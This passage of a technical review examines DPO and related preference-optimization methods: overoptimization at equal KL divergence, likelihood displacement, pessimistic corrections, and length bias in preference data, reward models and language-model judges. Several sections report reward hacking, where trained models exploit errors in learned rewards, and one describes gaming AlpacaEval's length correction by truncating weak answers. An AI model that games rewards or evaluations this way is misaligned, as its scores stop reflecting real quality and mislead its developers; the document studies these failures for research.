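For general chat, they fine-tuned the last four layers of the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the average score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges single answers, both methods raised the length-controlled win rate, from 26.0% for the original model to 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO.

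These comparisons support measuring the KL divergence on new responses, but they don't show that poor coverage caused DPO's lower scores. A larger β might also have kept the DPO models closer to the reference model. Experiments that compare methods at the same KL divergence avoid this problem.

### Overoptimization at equal KL divergence

Studying overoptimization with human judges is expensive because every stage of training would need new judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model to label the training data for a second reward model, the proxy. They then optimized against the proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

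Later researchers adapted the idea to DPO, which has no separate proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports experiments with DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, on models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. All three consistently overoptimized at different KL budgets. Limited computing power ruled out experiments on larger models.

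Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a similar design to compare offline and online training in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained with the IPO loss, which pulls the difference between the two log-ratios toward a fixed target, whereas DPO always favours a larger difference. The offline version used responses from a fixed dataset. In the online version, the current model wrote both responses and a preference model ranked them. They had trained the preference model on the same dataset, so the online version used no additional human judgements.

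The experiments covered summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat, and used a gold preference model to measure each trained model's win rate against a fixed baseline. For both the online and offline versions, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. At a given KL divergence, the online version generally did better, and its peak was higher on all four tasks. The difference in peaks was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two.

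This comparison partly controls for learning rate and number of epochs, which can both make a model move further, because the models compared had moved equally far. The tuning also favoured the offline version, since Tang and colleagues pooled its results over many settings and ran the online version with only one. They expect the findings to carry over to DPO because other losses show similar patterns, but they did not use the most capable models of the time.

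### What fresh responses change

Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations for the gap. Online training might benefit from more diverse responses. Offline training might suffer because a weaker model wrote its data. The preference model might be better at distinguishing good responses from bad ones. The gap might occur only with losses that contrast two responses, or it might disappear in larger models.

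None of the explanations was sufficient. Neither data coverage nor data quality alone convincingly accounted for the gap, which also persisted with a non-contrastive loss and in larger models. Building the dataset from responses generated by a model close to the starting policy did reliably help offline training.

This result weakens the idea that a dataset needs as much variety as possible. It fits better with the theoretical definition of coverage, which compares the data source with the policy in question. A varied dataset can still contain few responses like those the model will give, while samples from the starting policy resemble the model's responses early in training.

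The offline models were better than the online ones at identifying which of two recorded responses had won, but they wrote worse responses. The two abilities had little correlation across the experiments, so a low loss on recorded pairs is a poor guide to the quality of new responses. Similarly, the two policies in the earlier example had the same DPO loss but very different probabilities for response C.

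In online training, the model would sample C once C became common, and training would then make a bad C less likely unless the preference model overrated it. This would explain why online training improves the result at a given KL divergence without eliminating overoptimization.

### Where the lost probability goes

Preferred responses can lose probability during DPO training even as the loss improves, which is often called likelihood displacement. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) trace one cause to the small number of labels per pair. Most pairs are judged only once, so the preferred response wins every recorded comparison. The ideal log-ratio difference, which is the log-odds of the label divided by β, is then infinite for any β. They show that if no response appears in more than one pair, a policy can minimize the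 loss by giving every rejected response a probability near zero and every preferred response any positive probability, however small. Almost all the probability can then go to responses outside the dataset. With a larger β, training approaches this result more slowly, but the result is the same, so more epochs can make the problem worse.

They use a very simple model to show how shared parameters can direct the lost probability. The model picks each word independently, without regard to context. Suppose its vocabulary is "the", "flight", "leaves", "Monday" and "Friday", each with a starting probability of 20%. The preferred response is "the flight leaves Monday" and the rejected one is "the flight leaves Friday". The other three words appear equally often in both responses, so DPO raises only the score of "Monday" and lowers that of "Friday" by the same amount. A softmax then converts the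 scores to probabilities:

| Change in each score | Preferred response | Rejected response | "Monday" four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 0.20% | 0.03% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.06% | 0.001% | 24% |

The probability of the preferred response rises at first and then falls, while a meaningless response that no judge has seen becomes more likely than the preferred one. The DPO loss falls throughout because the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected response's keeps growing. A real language model need not fail in this way, because it takes context into account and can learn to favour "Monday" only at the end of the sentence. Fisch and colleagues' analysis predicts that the preferred response's probability falls fastest when the two responses are nearly alike, and they note that Razin and colleagues reported related findings in 2024.

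In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training of a small neural network can favour responses missing from the dataset. The task had eight prompts and eight possible responses, with one best response to each prompt, and the dataset compared only some of the pairs. In one case, DPO raised the probability of an uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated uncovered responses, but PPO, which measured the KL penalty on generated responses, kept the probabilities of uncovered ones low. The experiment confirms that gradient training can produce the effect, but a network with eight outputs is weak evidence of how often it occurs in language models.

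### Separating coverage from other causes

Xu and colleagues next used SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 expert comparisons. Each response has a label for whether it is safe. When both responses in a pair were safe, they preferred the more helpful one, and otherwise they preferred the safer one. They started from Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters in this version, after fine-tuning it on general instructions. Models supplied with the dataset scored helpfulness, relative to a released chatbot, and safety:

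| Training | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO on the recorded pairs | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after fine-tuning on safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| Same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| Same, also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| DPO on new responses, first round | −3.22 | 86.7% |
| DPO on new responses, fourth round | −2.96 | 99.9% |
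| PPO from the starting model | 1.69 | 99.5% |

Fine-tuning on safe responses from SafeRLHF before DPO raised the safety rate by 16.4 percentage points. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to a smaller mismatch between the reference policy and the data. But imitating safe responses could also make a model safer directly, and they don't report the fine-tuned model's safety rate before DPO, so their results can't separate the two effects.

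Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe added another nine points and made the model much more helpful. Training on these pairs can teach the model to give unsafe answers, because even the preferred response is unsafe. The gain came from changing the content of the comparisons rather than from better coverage, since the dataset became smaller.

After the second filter, every remaining pair contrasted a safe response with an unsafe one. Safety rose to 95.8%, but helpfulness fell by more than five points because the filter had removed the comparisons that rewarded it. Data selection also mattered in the offline RL experiments, but here it affected the results through what the model learned from the labels rather than through a general preference for staying within the data.

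For the "new responses" rows, the model fine-tuned on safe responses wrote new responses, and a learned reward model labelled them. Later rounds repeated the process with the latest DPO model. By the second round, 99.7% of responses were safe, close to PPO's result. Helpfulness stayed low, so the new responses were not enough for DPO to match PPO. These results also don't isolate the effect of coverage, because the source of the labels changed at the same time.

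### Accurate labels and failed programs

Labels are less noisy in programming tasks because test cases can check whether a program works. On APPS, a set of programming problems, Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per problem from the starting model and used the tests to build preference pairs. If none of the five was correct, they used a correct solution from the dataset. With Code Llama at 34 billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning solved 38.6% of introductory problems within five attempts, iterative DPO solved 34.2%, and PPO solved 44.4%. On competition problems, the same methods solved 3.9%, 3.7% and 9.1%, respectively.

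DPO did even worse on CodeContest, a harder set of problems. The preference pairs came from correct and incorrect programs in the dataset. After one epoch, the DPO model solved none of the test problems and often wrote meaningless fragments. The fine-tuned model had solved 15.2% when it could submit ten programs per problem, chosen from 1,000 attempts. The iterative version of DPO reached 3.2%, and PPO reached 22.4%.

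These failures make noisy labels an unlikely explanation. The collapse on CodeContest came after only one epoch, so it doesn't require prolonged training. But Xu and colleagues did not test the effect of the learning rate separately, and too large a step could damage the model within an epoch. Correct and incorrect programs can also share much of their code, and Fisch and colleagues expect preferred responses to lose probability fastest when the paired responses are this similar.

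Part of PPO's advantage came from careful tuning. A basic version with small batches solved 18.0% of introductory APPS problems, less than half the rate of the fine-tuned model. Larger batches and two other changes raised the rate to 44.4%. The study is therefore better evidence of what well-tuned PPO can achieve than of a fixed advantage over DPO.

The gap was smaller in ordinary dialogue. On a dataset of 170,000 comparisons of assistant responses, GPT-4 preferred PPO to DPO in 42% of cases and DPO to PPO in 30%, with ties in the rest. When DPO was trained on responses the model had generated itself, PPO's lead narrowed to 36% against 28%.

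### Adding pessimism to DPO

Huang and colleagues distinguish two possible causes of overoptimization. The data may lack necessary information, which a new loss can't fix, or training may make poor use of the information available. They favour the second explanation, based on offline RL theory. If they are right, adding pessimism should help even when the dataset stays the same.

Fisch and colleagues tested several ways to do this. Their basic method, distillation, trains an ordinary reward model $r$ on the preference data and then trains the policy to match its scores. With $u_1$ and $u_2$ as the two responses' log-ratios, the loss for a pair is

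$$\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta(u_1 - u_2)\big)^2$$

If the reward model's scores for the two responses differ by 1.2 and β is 0.1, the target log-ratio difference is 12, whereas DPO would keep pushing the difference higher. The reward model can score all the training responses in advance, so the method needs no new responses from the policy.

Distillation limits the implicit rewards but isn't pessimistic on its own. Fisch and colleagues made it pessimistic by adding the penalty $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which grows when the policy gives low probability to responses that the reference policy often produces. They also added this penalty directly to DPO, which gives the supervised-term method discussed earlier. A fourth method used five reward models. For each training batch, it chose the one that the policy's implicit rewards matched best, and applied the same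 penalty.

The test used TL;DR summaries and PaLM 2-XS, a Google language model. A separate "oracle" reward model labelled every pair of summaries and later judged the trained models. Fisch and colleagues biased the data on length by selecting training sets of 30,000 pairs. The share of pairs in which the longer summary won ranged from 20% to 80% across these sets, compared with 61% in the full relabelled data. Every label still agreed with the oracle, but a model trained on the 20% set could learn that short summaries were better, even though the oracle tended to prefer long ones.

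Every method improved on the starting model at every level of bias. When the longer summary won at most half the time, all three distillation methods significantly outperformed DPO and IPO. The method with five reward models generally did best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, simple distillation with a single reward model did best. Adding the pessimistic penalty to DPO without distillation had no benefit over the distillation methods.

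Distillation therefore explains much of the improvement, and the success of the five-model method depended on knowing in advance that the bias concerned summary length. Fisch and colleagues trained its reward models on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time. When the policy's training data favoured short summaries, the best-matching reward model often had the opposite bias. An alternative set of reward models, saved at different points in a single training run, brought no improvement.

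This experiment tests misleadingly selected comparisons more than missing responses, so it is only indirect evidence about coverage. Its result fits the theory that pessimism works when the candidate reward functions include a good alternative. But a developer who doesn't suspect a length bias has no reason to include a reward model that corrects for it.

The gains were small without deliberate bias. On a dataset of helpful dialogue, with a Gemini model as judge, the five-model method beat the starting policy 65.8% of the time, compared with 65.6% for simple distillation and 64.2% for DPO. Compared directly with DPO, the five-model method won 49.7% of cases and lost 46.9%. When simple distillation was compared with DPO, each won 48.2%.

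Other researchers have added pessimism to methods that optimize a policy against a learned preference or reward. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (2025) compares two pessimistic algorithms, P3O and PRPO, with DPO and REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm, on summarization and helpful dialogue, with a Gemini model as the judge. DPO and REINFORCE needed strong KL regularization to avoid reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting errors in the learned reward. The paper reports that P3O and PRPO also avoided reward hacking. Each method used the settings that gave its best evaluation score, so poor tuning alone does not explain DPO's need for strong regularization.

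### Pessimism's Paradox

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that more conservative DPO training made reward hacking worse during later online training. By "conservative" they mean using a large β, not assigning low values to responses with little evidence.

Sahoo and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open language model, on general chat preferences with β set to 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each version further on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, using the average score of three smaller reward models as the learned reward. The true reward was the share of correct answers. The "Goodhart gap" measured how far the learned reward exceeded the true one, after dividing each by its starting value. The total gap over the run, counting only the periods when it was positive, rose with β from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

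Three results are too few to establish this trend. If β had no effect, three different totals would still be in increasing order one time in six. The paper nevertheless gives a p-value below 0.05 for the perfect rank correlation. It also doesn't report how much the results vary between repeated runs.

The way the gap is calculated creates a more serious problem. The gap was negative for most of training, which by its definition means that the learned reward lagged behind the true one. Sahoo and colleagues instead interpret negative values as the learned reward overestimating performance. In the run with the lowest β, the gap also fell to about −3 million. A starting batch with no correct answers could produce such a number, because the calculation would then divide by a constant of about 0.00000012. If 36% of the answers in a later batch were correct, the normalized true reward would be about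 3 million.

In that case, almost any correct answer would make the gap extremely negative, and the damage total would exclude it. The run with the lowest β could then appear safest because of its first batch. The published results don't establish that this happened, but they make the totals hard to compare.

Sahoo and colleagues also used β to set the strength of the KL penalty during online training. Before an adjustment for each batch, the penalty coefficient for the highest β was nearly eight times that for the lowest. A stronger penalty should normally limit reward hacking, so it doesn't readily explain the reported increase. But the versions therefore differed in both stages of training, so the result can't be attributed to the first stage.

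The mechanism proposed by Sahoo and colleagues also has little support. They argue that a high β makes a model's responses less varied, which leaves the online stage with fewer ways to improve and more opportunity to exploit errors. They measured variety by entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over possible tokens. Entropy was almost the same for all three versions, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the version with the highest β gained a little during online training. Its responses were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data, although the reward models' scores for them differed more from one another.

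The paper's theoretical argument reverses the direction, claiming that entropy cannot increase with β when the proof in its appendix concludes that it cannot decrease. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by one unit, the ideal DPO policy gives the better one a probability of 96% when β is 0.31 and 60% when β is 2.38, so the larger β leaves more variety. With an uneven reference policy, a larger β can raise or lower entropy, because a large β mainly preserves whatever variety the reference policy already had.

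Sahoo and colleagues recommend keeping β below about 1.08, based on a curve with three adjustable parameters. They acknowledge that such a curve fits three data points exactly by construction. They propose that future benchmarks require at least three runs with different random seeds.

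## Measurements of length bias in preference data and judges

In most preference datasets that researchers have measured, the longer response wins more often, usually in 55% to 65% of pairs. Longer responses may deserve some of this advantage. Reward models and language-model judges vary more in how they treat length. Some older reward models strongly favour it, while several newer ones penalize it.

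### When a preference for length is a bias

A longer answer may contain more of what the user wanted. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length, since people often rate a thorough explanation above a vague one and sometimes ask for more detail. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) defines length bias in a judge as a tendency to favour longer responses even when they are no better. By that definition, counting how often longer answers win can't establish a bias without a separate measure of quality.

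*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares preference scores with a grading rubric for responses to clinical questions. The preferred responses were systematically longer, but preference scores were negatively associated with the rubric's safety-critical items. The longer responses were therefore not safer, though they may have been better in other ways.

Researchers separate length from quality in four main ways. They can keep the content the same and change only the number of words, which suits mathematics because a correct solution can be made wordier and stay correct. They can ask a model for a concise or detailed version of an answer, although the detailed version usually adds information too. They can fit a regression that predicts the winner from the difference in length and other variables, then remove the length term. Or they can state the desired length in the prompt.

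*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that prompts should state the desired length. A reasonable answer to a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could run to a few sentences or several pages, so a judge has no correct length to look for. The paper adds a word limit to 802 test prompts, and any answer over the limit automatically loses. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, exceeded the limit almost half the time. This doesn't fully remove the judge's length bias, because the judge sees the prompt without the limit and can still favour the longer of two answers that both meet it.

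### From a small imbalance to a strong correlation

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Long Way to Go* that a reward model can have a strong length bias even when the preference labels favour longer answers only slightly. They used three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, Stack ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote deliberately better and worse replies.

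| Dataset | Pairs in which the longer response won | Reward model accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Accuracy after balancing | Correlation after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

They measured the correlations by generating eight responses to each prompt and comparing the rewards with the lengths. They balanced a dataset by discarding pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each length difference.

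WebGPT had the smallest length imbalance but the strongest correlation between length and reward, so how often the longer response was preferred didn't predict how much the reward model favoured length. Balancing the data removed the correlation on WebGPT but left the reward model barely better than guessing. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation.

On most pairs, the reward models gave the two responses similar scores even after several passes through the data. Their confident predictions mostly favoured the longer response, as did most of their confident mistakes. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the models may rely too heavily on a few easy examples in which the longer response was preferred.

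They also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored content:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

This reward is highest when a response has the target length $L$, set above the starting model's average length. After PPO training with this reward, the models beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. PPO with the learned reward models achieved 58%, 58% and 63%.

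The language models that judged these comparisons may have had a length bias of their own, but that can't be the whole explanation. Choosing the longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these responses were longer than those of the models trained with the formula. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so PPO had to reach the target length with more descriptive answers.

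### Human labels

Newer counts of human preferences look much like the older ones. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, examined about 155,000 votes from Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. Users preferred the shorter answer in 40.3% of pairs, so the longer one won at most 59.7%. The researchers don't claim that length caused the votes. The same figure could appear without any length bias if better chatbots tended to write longer answers.

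*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports a similar imbalance in 3,200 pairs from OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written answers ranked by people. The preferred answer was longer in 1,894 pairs, shorter in 1,083, and within ten words of the other answer's length in 223. However, the paper may have swapped the two larger counts. It later adds word limits that turn a longer winner into a loser, and reports 1,083 such reversals. Its procedure should have reversed every pair with a clearly longer winner, which would be 1,894 pairs by the first count.

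*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that preferred responses in another preference dataset had a mean length of 956 characters, and rejected ones 940. But longer responses can be preferred more often even when the mean difference is this small. The difference would also be 16 characters if the preferred response were 100 characters longer in 60% of pairs and 110 characters shorter in the other 40%.

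Some human preference for length probably comes from inattention. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's chatbot comparison site, warns that some users may not read both answers before voting and may rely on length, tone or formatting instead. It also says such effects are hard to separate from real preferences when users write their own prompts. None of these datasets holds content fixed, so they are better evidence of how often people choose longer answers than of why.

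### Newer reward models

Reward models often label data for DPO, so their biases can enter training in place of human ones. *PIKA* (2025) examined 5,000 prompts, for each of which a reward model had scored five candidate responses. The preferred responses were on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the correlation between reward and length was 0.31. The paper concludes that length was not the dominant factor, but the reward model preferred the longest candidate 30.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

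Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that reward models can be biased toward either longer or shorter answers. They tested five reward models on questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Four were recent and scored near the top of a public leaderboard, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa, a smaller language model. Each question had a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a verbose rewrite of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose.

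The DeBERTa model usually chose the correct answer when that answer was verbose, but was near chance when it was concise. Several newer models were instead more accurate when the correct answer was concise. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. A reward model may reasonably penalize a 477-word solution to a school mathematics problem, but it should not prefer a wrong answer because that answer is shorter.

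The same newer models may still give higher rewards to longer answers on other tasks. On RewardBench2, a broader test, the rank correlation between reward and length was 0.611 for the DeBERTa model and 0.267 for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models that overcorrected on mathematics. These correlations combine responses to many prompts, so differences between the prompts could explain part of them. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 responses to each prompt, the correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. Singhal and colleagues found much higher correlations, 0.55 to 0.72, with eight responses per prompt, but the two experiments used different prompts and different models to write the responses.

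Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias. They compared a reward model's internal activations for concise and verbose answers, found the direction in which they differed most on average, and deleted the component along that direction before the model calculated its reward. On RewardBench2, this reduced the DeBERTa model's correlation from 0.611 to 0.067. It slightly increased Skywork-Llama-8B's, from 0.267 to 0.305, which is consistent with that model having penalized verbosity.

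### Language-model judges

Language-model judges often prefer longer answers, but they don't reward every kind of added length. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write several versions of its answers and judge them against its ordinary ones, so a 50% win rate meant no preference. Pasting the same answer three times lowered the win rate below 50%, as did filling answers with broad, unrelated details. Asking for detailed answers raised the win rate, and asking for concise ones lowered it.

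Hu and colleagues propose that a judge's preference depends on a response's "desirability", which includes correctness and consistency, and its "information mass", the amount of information it contains. On this view, length matters mainly because longer answers contain more information. They measure information mass by conditional entropy, which reflects how unpredictable a text is given the prompt. Unpredictable text isn't always useful, so their experiment shows that GPT-4 rewards detail but doesn't show that users want all of it. In one of their examples, people preferred a concise answer to the longer one that GPT-4 chose.

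AdapAlpaca compares each answer being tested with a baseline answer in the same length range. This prevents a judge from rewarding a large difference in length, but it doesn't show which length would have suited the user.

Whether a judge prefers longer or shorter answers can also depend on the prompts and the intended reader. In one comparison in *ProDS* (2025), the answers that GPT-4 preferred were 7% shorter than those it rejected. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) found almost no overall length difference in preference pairs written for imaginary users, but the preferred answers for AI professors were clearly longer. The paper suggests that the data reflect an assumption that professors like detail.

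Features other than length can also mislead a judge. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote incorrect answers to add features that judges might overvalue, such as novelty, while trying to keep the original conclusions. Across seven language models used as judges, this raised the average error rate by 6.9 percentage points. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the error rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%. Their checks indicated that added length didn't cause the effect, so controlling for length would not be enough to make these judges reliable. Experiments that rewrite answers at another length may also accidentally change other features that affect the judge.

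### The length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate

AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, and uses another copy of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Its designers didn't originally control for length, because human judgements in their data showed similar biases. But developers could then raise their models' scores by making the answers longer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, introduced a correction based on logistic regression. In simplified notation, it predicts the probability that the tested model wins on instruction $x$ as

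$$\sigma\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{len}}}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $\Delta_{\text{len}}$ is the length difference between the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference for this model. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, $\gamma_x$, which is estimated from all models together, and $\psi$ measures how the tested model's advantage changes with that difficulty.

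After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero, keep the other two terms, and average the predicted win rates over all instructions. Suppose $\phi$ is 1 and a model has no advantage apart from length, so $\theta$ and $\psi$ are zero. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's would win 68% of the time, and an answer three standard deviations longer would win 73%. With the length difference set to zero, the win rate is 50%.

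To find out how easily developers could still influence the score, they asked models to be as concise as possible or as detailed as possible:

| Model | Raw win rate: concise | Detailed | Difference (points) | Length-controlled: concise | Detailed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.4 | 41.9% | 51.6% | 9.7 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 13.8 | 21.6% | 33.8% | 12.2 |
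| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 15.2 | 18.2% | 30.3% | 12.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 10.9 | 23.0% | 23.2% | 0.2 |

The correction reduced GPT-4 Turbo's range from 41 points to about 10 and almost eliminated Mixtral's, but Claude 2.1's fell only from 15 points to 12. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* found similar variation when only the length requested in the prompt changed. The length-controlled win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained with DPO to follow length instructions moved between about 23% and 29%.

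Such changes don't necessarily mean the correction failed, because a request for brevity can also remove useful content. If longer answers win because they contain details the user needs, the regression may overcorrect by attributing part of that advantage to length and removing it.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression can separate a model's quality from the effect of length only if the model gives both long and short answers, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check this. If nearly all of a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's, the data contain little information about how the model would do at equal length.

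Developers could also exploit the correction by shortening their worst answers. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters but kept those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the poor results to short length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. A penalty on large values of $\phi$ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

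Length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with the Arena leaderboard from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07). Arena votes also favour longer answers on average, so close agreement with Arena doesn't show that the corrected score is free of length bias.

### From labels to a trained model

Even a modest imbalance in the labels could have a large effect on DPO. Suppose two responses differ only in length and judges choose the longer one 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the ideal log-ratio difference derived earlier is about 4, so ideal training would multiply the odds of the longer response by about 58. Real pairs also differ in content, and if content predicts the labels well, the model may rely less on length. The share of pairs in which the longer response wins is therefore not enough to predict which of these features the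 model will learn, just as it didn't predict the reward models' biases in the experiments of Singhal and colleagues.

Measurements on a fixed dataset are also limited because a trained model writes new responses. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove that scores on such a dataset can't distinguish a successful correction for length from one that shifts the bias to another feature or lowers true quality. This holds even if the evaluators know the true reward of every response in the dataset.

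Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO and one of the newer reward models. Adding a length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. The experiment didn't use DPO, but the theoretical analysis covers it. They recommend testing a correction on responses from at least two optimized models, and measuring changes in confidence and flattery as well as length and correctness.

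## Training experiments on response length under DPO

In most published experiments, DPO makes a model's answers longer, often by 10% to 40% and sometimes to about twice the length of the training answers. Preference labels that slightly favour length could cause much of this increase, and summing scores over tokens can amplify it. Several corrections shorten the answers, but some make them too short or shift the bias to other features.

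### Answers longer than the training data

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters on two datasets of human preferences. HH, short for "Helpful and Harmless", contains conversations with an AI assistant, and TL;DR contains the Reddit summaries described earlier. Response lengths, in tokens, were as follows:

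| Dataset | Responses | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | Preferred | 79.6 | 57 | 74.0 |
| HH | Rejected | 75.7 | 51 | 73.3 |
| TL;DR | Preferred | 37.9 | 36 | 13.9 |
| TL;DR | Rejected | 35.2 | 34 | 13.4 |

Preferred responses were only about 5% longer than rejected ones in HH and 8% longer in TL;DR. After DPO, the models' answers were about twice as long on average as the responses in the data. Park and colleagues repeated the training with β set to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. Lower values of β, which let the model move further from the reference policy, produced longer answers.

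With β = 0.1 on HH, answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate against the preferred responses in the data, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at about the same time. Over the rest of the two epochs, length and KL divergence kept rising but the win rate did not. Park and colleagues suspect that the model quickly exploited GPT-4's bias toward long answers and failed to learn subtler signs of quality. But training did not use GPT-4's judgements, so the model could have learned to favour long answers only from the human labels.

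At least three things could lengthen the responses: a loss that sums log-probabilities over tokens, extrapolation to lengths that are rare in the data, and labels that favour longer responses. They could also reinforce one another.

### A loss that adds up tokens

A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so small changes build up over a long response. Suppose every token has a log-ratio of 0.05 and β is 0.1. A 100-token answer then has an implicit reward of 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, and a 300-token answer has 1.5. The difference of 1 gives the longer answer a predicted 73% chance of being preferred, even though its tokens have the same log-ratio as the shorter answer's.

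*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that this sum biases DPO toward length. When the preferred response is longer, its extra tokens inflate the margin between the two implicit rewards, and when it is shorter, the margin is too small. The paper concludes that long preferred responses have too much influence on training and short ones too little. Only part of this conclusion follows from the loss. A longer response contributes more terms to each update, but the weight on a pair shrinks as its margin grows, so an inflated margin makes later updates from that pair smaller.

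The sum of token log-ratios also cannot create a preference for length from balanced labels, at least at the start of training. If a training step raises the log-ratio of every recorded token by the same small amount, each pair's margin changes in proportion to how much longer the preferred response is than the rejected one. All pairs start with equal weight, so these changes cancel if preferred responses are longer as often as they are shorter, and by the same amount. They don't quite cancel in HH, where preferred responses are 3.9 tokens longer on average, so the sum can amplify an imbalance already in the labels.

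An experiment by Lu and colleagues fits this reading. They took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs. The preferred response was always longer in one set and always shorter in the other. They trained Tulu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on each set and on the full data, using both DPO and their own method, SamPO, which removes the effect of unequal token counts. These are the average scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, where the starting model scored 49.7:

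| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Preferred response always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| Full dataset | 52.0 | 52.8 |

On the set where every preferred response was the shorter one, DPO's instruction-following score fell to 6%, while SamPO's was 34%. Both methods used the same pairs, so DPO's token sum must have contributed to the drop. The result shows that the sum can amplify a bias already in the data, but not that it favours long answers. The scores also measure accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about length.

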